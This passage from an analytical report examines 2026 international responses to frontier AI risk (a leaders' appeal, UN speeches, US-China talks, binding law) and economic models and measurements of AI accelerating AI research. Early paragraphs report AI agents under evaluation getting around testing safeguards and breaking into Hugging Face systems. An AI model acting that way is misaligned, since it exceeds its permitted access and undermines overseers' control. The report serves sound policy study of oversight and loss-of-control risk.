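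OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the activity, which a sceptic could take as evidence that people remain in control. The experts replied that this was no assurance about more capable agents. They declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control and, according to the panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, issued no recommendations. They did add to the case for common rules by observing that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern, which is a reason to share reports even if AI never improves itself.

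### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On the same day, leaders brought together by Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office posted in full. Its 22 signatories at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore. The appeal stayed open for others to sign.

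The document does not contain the words "singularity", "superintelligence" or "self-improvement". The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to real systems. They also cited a warning from scientists and executives that the pace of development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". They concluded that industry, governments and society had to act now and that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control.

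The leaders committed themselves to very little about the first of the five premises, since development might be too fast for regulators without any feedback loop. They described the harm as serious, but not as irreversible or existential. A prime minister who thought the singularity a fantasy could have signed, which probably helps explain the number of signatures. But if the danger is only that some AI systems break into other people's computers, national law might be enough, and a new international institution becomes harder to justify.

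The appeal ends in three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

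The first request, which sounds the strictest, would require a law, because a company cannot make a test mandatory for its competitors. The leaders did not promise to pass one. Several news outlets, including Gulf News in *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*, reported the appeal as a call for binding rules, although the word "binding" does not appear in its text.

Testing before deployment is also poorly suited to incidents like the summer's. OpenAI was still training and evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and they had not yet reached any customer, so the danger arose during the tests. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution had the same gap.

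The third request could cover models still in the laboratory, since a capability threshold applies to what a model can do, whether or not it has been released. It also improves on the milestones that the White House committee collected in 2016, because passing a threshold would trigger a response, though only a meeting of states. The leaders left open which abilities count, who measures them and what the states could decide when they met. A meeting might be useful if the thresholds were low enough to give a year's notice. In an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, the next system might arrive before the states had met.

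The United States, China and India did not sign. According to the panel's July report, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, so the institution that the signatories hoped to explore would begin without the countries that have most of the computing power it would need to check. Of the G7 countries, only Canada and Germany were among the first signatories. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, was not among them, and neither was France, although President Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls that same week.

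The United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which required almost nothing. Neither country joined when leaders asked for more in 2026. The leaders also promised not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. That promise was probably necessary to bring in countries such as Kenya and South Africa, because governments without large AI companies have reason to fear that safety rules will keep the technology in the hands of those who already have it.

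### Guterres and "responsible pacing"

Some company heads had called for a slowdown before the leaders met. In mid-September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that companies and governments coordinate one. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

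Guterres responded on 16 September that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He called "runaway artificial intelligence" one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. His objection to voluntary pauses resembles Vinge's objection to laws, but Vinge had concluded that stopping was futile, whereas Guterres concluded that slowing down would require government involvement, coordination and verification.

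The UN Secretary-General said there was no time to properly prepare the General Assembly to serve as a summit on the subject, though holding one would make sense "at the right moment". In his farewell address on 22 September, he urged leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and work towards a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*).

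This went clearly beyond his request at Davos in 2024, when he asked governments and companies for their own risk management frameworks. He now wanted a shared framework, and his request also covered the speed of development. But advancing the conditions for pacing falls well short of asking anyone to slow down, and he did not name a speed, a threshold or a date.

His reasons were also broader than the singularity argument. He told the assembly that power was passing from governments to a handful of companies and individuals, and that the danger was technology without accountability. In ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, he compared the task to the Cold War, when rivals set up channels to reduce misunderstandings and prevent catastrophe. He wanted the same urgency about AI, along with a ban on killer robots and protection for children. These demands would all be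 reasonable even if AI stopped improving.

### Company heads at the Security Council

The version of the argument closest to Good's came from industry leaders, at a Security Council meeting that France convened on 23 September. Amodei warned that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, and of "model capabilities accelerating beyond developers' ability to control them" (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Altman said that people could lose control of the future to AI, but he also warned against "doomerism" and promised a middle path (Mint, *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026).

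Amodei's proposals were modest compared with his warning. He suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation methods that keep pace with AI and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Three years earlier, his colleague Jack Clark had told the Security Council that no such testing standards existed. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but the promise covers only releases, and Anthropic would decide how much is necessary.

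Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, had the most direct experience of the summer's break-in but drew a different lesson from it. His company had defended itself with AI, using a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than American ones. He thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, and he warned against narratives based on fear. He still agreed with the others on the need for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. If his account of the defence is right, restricting the strongest models to a few approved users could leave victims worse protected. His account is weaker evidence about what would happen with a system that outperformed every defender.

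Bengio challenged the executives who spoke at the same meeting, urging governments to reject the idea that competition leaves AI companies no choice. The companies had started the race themselves and could decide otherwise, he argued, as Yeni Şafak reports. This is persuasive for companies within one country, since a government can bind all of them at once, but less so for the race between countries, where no one has authority over all the competitors. Bengio's answer was that none of the Council's members could contain the threat alone, as Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports.

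Some people suspect that leading companies ask for rules in order to burden smaller rivals. In *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* (The Indian Express), a technology adviser thought the suspicion deserved attention but did not settle the matter, because the case for rules does not depend on what chief executives want. Council members disagreed about how to respond to the briefing.

### Trump's "super intelligence"

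A week before he spoke at the General Assembly, President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. On 22 September, less than an hour after Guterres spoke, he told delegates that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also announced that his government would call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. The leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence" (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

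American documents now use "super intelligence" for all AI, including programs that sort photographs. The renaming did not mean that Trump thought machines had surpassed people. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, by which they mean a system that does not yet exist, but the White House uses the term for the existing AI industry, which it promises to encourage. This makes the public record harder to interpret, because an American official who speaks of the risks of "SI" may be talking about ordinary software.

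Trump gave two reasons for rejecting control. The first was the race with China, which he said the United States was leading. He expected the technology to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and said he would "encourage it, not rein it in". The US-China commission had reasoned similarly in 2024, arguing that the United States needed to win because the technology was so important. As his second reason, he said that the people warning about AI had also warned about global warming and been wrong.

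That second reason is about who is speaking, not whether they are right. It also misdescribes them, since the loudest warnings of the month came from the heads of American AI companies. Trump left some room for national action. He said the government would watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice, and Mint reports in *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to keep the ability to intervene. The administration rejected the claim that no state can deal with AI alone, and reserved the right to decide for itself whether any action was needed.

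### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made a more specific legal proposal on 26 September, when he asked the General Assembly to consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves detailed duties for later agreements. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye also called for a common legal framework in his speech.

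Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He said a new institution might take on some functions like those of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Like Dowden in 2023, he argued that rules need not slow anyone down, comparing them to brakes and traffic lights.

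Ministers can agree on a framework convention quickly because it settles so little, and states can add to it as evidence arrives. That makes it a good answer to the panel's evidence dilemma if AI develops gradually. If it does not, the climate precedent is discouraging, because states adopted the climate convention in 1992 and the first agreement with binding emissions targets did not take effect until 2005. The adviser writing in The Indian Express found a similar record in cybersecurity, where UN experts first met in 2004 and the norms they wrote are still voluntary.

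### What Washington and Beijing agreed

President Xi Jinping did not attend the General Assembly. In July he had said that no single country should dominate AI and urged international cooperation, consistent with China's earlier positions. In a conversation in New York, Balakrishnan gave a reason to doubt that Beijing would accept a pause. He said that China had missed the industrial revolution, had suffered a century of humiliation as a result, and had no intention of missing the next one.

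Two days after Trump's speech, Xi met him in Washington. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" (both texts are quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said that the leaders had also agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

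The channel addresses the fear that if AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American systems on their own, the victim might take it for a deliberate attack. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the break-in was not deliberate. A hotline could prevent such a mistake from turning into a conflict, but it would not stop the agents or reveal how fast the other side's laboratories were moving. An investor quoted in the same article asked what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

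In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). This would address the gap that Clark and Amodei had described to the Security Council, and any later agreement on capability thresholds would need such shared methods. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

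The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Unlike the first rule, the second would allow autonomous action in smaller matters. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding appears to extend an old one. It covers the use of AI in war, so it would not apply to an AI system that improved itself in a civilian laboratory.

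Xi also told Trump that their countries should keep AI under human control, while Trump repeated at the same gathering that he opposed global rules, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Meanwhile, Washington was tightening its restrictions on chip sales to China. Both governments promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

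### What is binding

The leaders' appeal, Guterres's proposals and the panel's findings create no legal duties. Neither do the understandings between Trump and Xi, as far as either government has described them, so either could ignore a call on the hotline without breaking a treaty. A framework convention would bind the states that ratified it, but Balakrishnan had only asked others to explore the idea.

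The Security Council could in principle do more, since the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out its decisions. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto those decisions, so the Council cannot bind either country against its will. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

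The binding rules remain regional and national. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's duties on the makers of the largest models, and California's law covers large developers in that state. Companies from outside Europe must meet the EU's duties if they want to sell there, so the EU law has some of the effect of an international rule. It can require a company to look for the risk of losing control, but it cannot require a laboratory in another country to stop work on a model that is never offered in Europe.

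The two presidents' next chance to talk is the G20 summit that Trump will host in Miami in December. Guterres leaves office on December 31, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the AI summit that Guterres had found no time for.

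## Could AI that improves AI set off runaway progress?

In theory, AI that improves AI could set off runaway progress. The first premise of the argument for regulation depends on how much faster each generation of AI would improve on the last, which Good's definition does not specify. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability AI gains when its existing ability is used to improve it. Economists have since modelled this mathematically. So far, their work and the evidence suggest that progress will probably never become infinitely fast, but that a large temporary speed-up is hard to rule out.

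### A model of the feedback loop

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that when S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work of the same quality. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they duplicate some of one another's work. Each discovery also tends to make the next one harder. The economist Charles Jones combined these two effects in a 1995 model of economic growth, which recent writers have adapted to AI.

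As long as people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows with S, and S improves at the rate

dS/dt = c × S^(1 + a)

Here c sets the initial pace, and a is the gain from more research effort minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Suppose the gain is 0.6 and the rate is 0.5, so that a is 0.1. Doubling the research effort makes research about 1.52 times as productive (2 to the power 0.6), while doubling S makes each further percentage gain about 1.41 times as hard (2 to the power 0.5). The ratio of the two is 2 to the power 0.1, or about 1.07, so S now grows about 7 per cent faster than before.

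If a is above zero, each doubling of S takes less time than the last. If a is zero, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If a is below zero, the software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months, so that S initially grows at a rate of fourfold a year. That pace is realistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several estimates of recent progress in AI software, most between threefold and tenfold a year.

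| Value of a | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 7% shorter | 2.2 years | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 0 | the same | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| −0.1 | about 7% longer | 2.9 years | 7 years | 21 years |

With a = 0.1, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.5 years, and the curve turns vertical. Hutter's example of computing speed uses the same mathematics, with infinitely many doublings in four years.

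The three cases look similar at first. After five doublings, the fastest is only about eight months ahead of the slowest, although progress eventually becomes infinite in the fastest case and gradually slows in the slowest. The value of a is also a small difference between two larger numbers that nobody can measure precisely, so a modest error in either can change its sign.

### Why the curve may never turn vertical

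In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord showed that part of this result comes from the form of the equation, which treats improvement as continuous, as if slightly better software immediately began doing slightly better research. In practice, AI systems have to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term also used for epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

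Suppose an AI system's ability starts at 2 and improves by the square of its current level. If improvement is continuous, at that rate per year, ability becomes infinite after six months. If each round of self-improvement instead takes a year and adds the square once, ability goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after four years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite on every date because only finitely many rounds have taken place.

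The curve can therefore turn vertical only if infinitely many trips fit into a finite time, so the trips must get shorter fast enough. If the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and the curve never turns vertical, however much each trip adds. If each trip instead takes half as long as the last, the total is two years, and the curve turns vertical even if each trip adds only the same small amount. Hutter's example works this way, since each generation of chips arrives in half the time of the one before.

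Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but better methods for training a model from scratch take months, and a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of the whole, so they would probably run out if the slower parts did not change.

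The simple equation misses a kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. Such growth occurs only under unusual assumptions if improvement is continuous, but it is normal when each trip takes time and the gains per trip keep rising. So in the worked example with a = 0.1, there would not be infinitely many doublings within 7.5 years. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up until the trips could get no shorter, continue exponentially at that faster pace, and then level off as the software approached some limit.

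Ord also concludes that regulators cannot confirm or rule out vertical growth from a few months of measurements, because it depends on the entire future course of the loop. Even a rise in monthly growth from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30 would not show that a singularity was coming. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he still found one credible. He argued that AI had taken over much of the coding, but that coding might not be what holds research back. Research also requires choosing which experiments to run, noticing important conceptual problems and inventing new designs, and AI had not shown it could do these. Even if it could, progress might flatten out as the problems grew more complex.

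The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a strong reply, reported in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). AI improved very quickly at mathematics, where it can practise thousands of times and check every answer, and he argues that it can do the same in AI research. His case is strongest for small improvements that a computer can test cheaply, such as making a model run faster. It is weaker for new model designs, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cost much more to check.

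### Walsh's objections

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) collected six objections to the singularity, at a time when AI was far weaker. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. Exponential growth is a weaker standard for a singularity than Ord's vertical curve, because it is only the middle case in the model above.

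His first objection, adapted from Vinge, is that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Speed alone does not produce new abilities, so faster chips need not produce smarter machines. This is a good objection to arguments that rely only on computing speed. But once an AI system can do useful research, doing it faster matters a great deal. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year without changing the shape of the curve.

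Walsh's "meta-intelligence" objection, which he considered one of the strongest, was that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. People, not the speech recognition systems themselves, had improved the learning methods behind those systems. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but AI systems now write code for their successors and run experiments on them. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. AI may still be much better at improving some parts of the research than others.

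He also saw no reason why runaway progress should begin at human-level intelligence. He was probably right, but as Chalmers had noted, the loop could begin below that level.

Walsh's last two objections were that intelligence may have a ceiling and that some problems get harder so quickly that no exponential improvement in computers can keep up. He admitted that the ceiling need not be close to human level, and a loop that stopped after a thousandfold gain would still change a great deal. AI researchers also don't need to solve the hardest problems exactly, and for decades people have improved AI with approximate methods that work well enough.

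The remaining objection was diminishing returns. Walsh, like Chalmers, pointed out that if gains halve with each generation, they never add up to an explosion. The arithmetic is correct, but only evidence can show whether gains actually shrink that fast.

### Thorstad's case for scepticism

The philosopher David Thorstad has made a more systematic case against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders, including Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have relied on implausible assumptions about growth. He counters that good ideas become harder to find, some steps in research hold up all the others, and chips and energy face physical limits. He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear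 gains in tasks such as chess.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because it depends on how people measure skill. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and Ord notes that the same progress is linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Walsh himself had made the general point that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. But a vertical curve stays vertical on either scale, so Ord's conditions do not depend on which one is used.

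Thorstad's point about evidence is stronger against the claim that a singularity will happen than against the policy argument, which requires only that a leap be too likely to ignore. He distinguishes the claim he rejects from weaker economic claims about AI and growth, which he considers highly contentious but worth serious consideration. A regulator can accept his whole argument and still worry about a large leap that falls short of the one he rejects. The regulator would need some evidence for that too, though less than Thorstad asks of his opponents.

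### Estimates of the returns to research

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, they found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Teresa Fort and colleagues dispute the general pattern. In a paper described in EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, they examined more than four decades of data on American firms and found that the firms get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research.

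Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, their figure is weaker evidence against Good's loop than it first appears. The loop would stop only if ideas got harder to find faster than research effort grew. An 18-fold rise in the number of researchers is just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times over some forty years. If each doubling of density had also doubled research effort, as it might if the chips themselves were doing the research, effort would have grown much faster than ideas got harder to find. The comparison is rough, because progress in software may not behave like progress in chips, and chipmakers also spent far more on equipment over those years.

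Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden made this comparison for AI software in 2025. They estimated how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If this number is above one and AI does all the research, progress speeds up. Their central estimate was about 1.2, which matches the worked example when a is 0.1 (0.6 divided by 0.5). They concluded that, once AI fully automated AI research, there was about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would bring more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would bring more than ten.

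Their range, from 0.4 to 3.6, matters more than the central figure. If the gain from extra effort stays at 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months, the top of the range gives a curve that turns vertical in just under two years. At the bottom of the range, ten doublings take almost 300 years. The data are therefore consistent with either runaway progress or a near standstill. They come from a period when people did the research and companies were adding chips very quickly, so these returns may not apply to AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips.

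The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2026. According to Noahpinion, they showed that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They then estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find, which made an explosion less likely. However, rising costs per unit of progress are compatible with all three cases in the model, since ideas get harder to find even with a = 0.1. Their finding does rule out the assumption that AI research is exempt from a pattern many other fields have shown.

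Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close today's loop is to sustaining itself. They assumed that AI software and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year, which puts the return at about one, the borderline. But AI does not yet do all the research, so they also needed to know how much a more capable model adds to research effort. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

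The economists' rough estimate for the period since early 2025 was about 9 per cent, or roughly three-fifths of the level needed to sustain the loop. That is probably too high, because it uses a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's own staff, which they thought was very likely an overestimate. But they believe the return is rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

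In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop of AI improving AI would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. His estimate puts that point much further off than Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest. Naam added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

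### Computing power and other bottlenecks

All these estimates depend on whether something other than intelligence holds research back. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a result by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that automating invention leads to runaway growth only if the automation is complete. If people still have to do some important part of the work, growth settles at a steady rate. For example, if AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go ten times as fast. Better AI could speed it up further only by taking over some of the work people still did.

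Computing power could be a bottleneck. Researchers test ideas by training models, and according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million automated researchers with the same number of chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. The evidence on how far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips is inconclusive.

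A further difficulty is that new methods have brought much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones, according to a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In an extreme version, better software helps only up to a point that depends on the number of chips, and then progress stops until companies get more. Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies were rapidly adding chips, so they had every reason to look for methods that worked at large scale. If chips became scarce, AI researchers might look for and find different methods.

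More AI agents may also add less than the model assumes. Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents at once solves problems faster but does much less to solve harder ones, though he acknowledged that there was less experimental data than he would have liked. In the model, this would lower the 0.6, and if it fell below 0.5, the loop would slow down. Still, Patel calculates that a single AI researcher working ten times as fast as a human, around the clock, would do roughly 50 times as much in a week.

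The supply of chips can also grow. Better AI earns more money, which companies spend on more chips to produce even better AI. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also expect abundant AI to speed up technology and production outside the AI industry. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues adapted from their work, the strengths of these loops add together, so a software loop too weak to sustain itself could become self-sustaining with help from the others. These wider loops are slower because they run through the rest of the economy, which would give governments more time. Chips and factories are also much easier to see than software.

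Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind that work, now leads research at Anthropic. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports his warning that fully automating AI research could trigger a significant growth explosion within three years. Aghion and his co-authors also identified full automation as the condition. Three years is short compared with the time most treaties take to negotiate.

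### Which abilities would improve

As Chalmers noted, growth in one ability need not bring growth in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, mostly in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. The loop needs only these narrow abilities.

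The economist Robin Hanson made a stronger version of this point in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias. He doubted that large gains confined mostly to mathematics and coding would soon have huge effects on society, because AI was doing little to improve most other jobs. The exception, he thought, was that a single AI far ahead of the rest in military and security uses of code could upset the balance of power. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed likewise questioned whether automating AI research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field.

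The choice of measure can create a singularity that means very little. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. That time becomes infinite once the system is perfectly reliable at a fixed set of tasks, even if it cannot learn a new job. A treaty triggered by such a measure could therefore respond to an infinite score that posed no danger, and miss a more important change in a measure that stayed finite.

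These objections weaken the argument that an explosion in AI research would lead to a system that outperforms people at everything. They offer no reassurance to a regulator worried about hacking, because computer security is one of the fields where a computer can check the results.

### How much of this the argument needs

The case for early rules doesn't depend on runaway progress, or even on a being positive. The EU took five years and four months to go from proposing the AI Act to being able to enforce its rules on the largest models. In that time, the software in the worked example becomes about 300 times as efficient when a is −0.1, 1,600 times when a is zero and 275,000 times when a is 0.1. At the threefold annual improvement that Cunningham and colleagues assume, actual software would become about 350 times as efficient. A law can therefore fall far behind AI even while progress is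 slowing, although a 350-fold gain in efficiency does not make a system 350 times as capable or dangerous.

Noahpinion takes this as a reason to argue less about explosions. It argues that at the current steady rate, AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, whether or not anyone calls that a singularity. It also argues that slowing progress by half would postpone an explosion by only two to five years, a delay it dismisses as unimportant. That delay could matter a great deal to a legislature, since the AI Act took about five years.

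Recursive self-improvement could make the gap between AI and the law much wider. At ten times the old pace, the period the EU needed between proposing its law and enforcing it would contain more than fifty years of AI progress. Even a six-month burst would bring five years' worth, about as much as the EU had to deal with in that period. If other fields sped up as much, a decade would bring a century of change. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists penicillin, the atomic bomb and the internet among the developments of the past century.

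So Ord's and Thorstad's objections, the most successful ones, defeat a stronger claim than the policy argument makes. The objections about bottlenecks do more damage to the policy argument, because they also limit the smaller speed-up it relies on. If people still have to do a third of the research at the old pace, research can go at most three times as fast, however good the AI becomes.

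## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

The growth model cannot show which of its cases the world is in, because nobody knows the returns to research precisely enough. The alternative is to measure how much AI has sped up AI research so far. In 2026 two leading companies published internal figures on this, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks examining one of the companies, Anthropic. METR's best estimate is that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the gain. It is much less clear that AI could sustain this pace without people. Almost all the data come from companies with a commercial interest in the answer.

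### Lines of code and staff estimates

Measures that are easy to count, such as lines of code, are poor measures of progress. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that each of its engineers was producing about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but added that this almost certainly overstates the true gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

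In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, with an older model, they had estimated about half that. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

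In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff estimated the lowest value of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier studies in which people misjudged how much AI helped them. Controlled trials should avoid this problem, but they have become harder to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that its trial of software developers was probably missing the heaviest AI users and the tasks on which AI helps most, so it probably underestimated how much AI speeds up their work.

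OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, includes a better measure of the tools' value. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If 60 per cent of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, each remaining person does about 1.7 times as much. The question was hypothetical and the two companies asked different things, but 1.7 is far below 12.

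### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's November report also estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

For an earlier report of the same name, published in September, OpenAI (2026) had an AI system judge whether each task had succeeded. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would have taken, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI revised its method for the November report, so the two reports are not strictly comparable.

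The rise may also partly reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate, which OpenAI warned about, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, the success rate rises even if the agents haven't improved. If they delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, the figures understate the improvement.

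Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 per cent in launching them, and 25 per cent in writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 58 per cent for analysis. A research project involves many such tasks in sequence. If four tasks in a row each had a 46 per cent chance of success, and failures were independent, agents would complete all four without help less than 5 per cent of the time.

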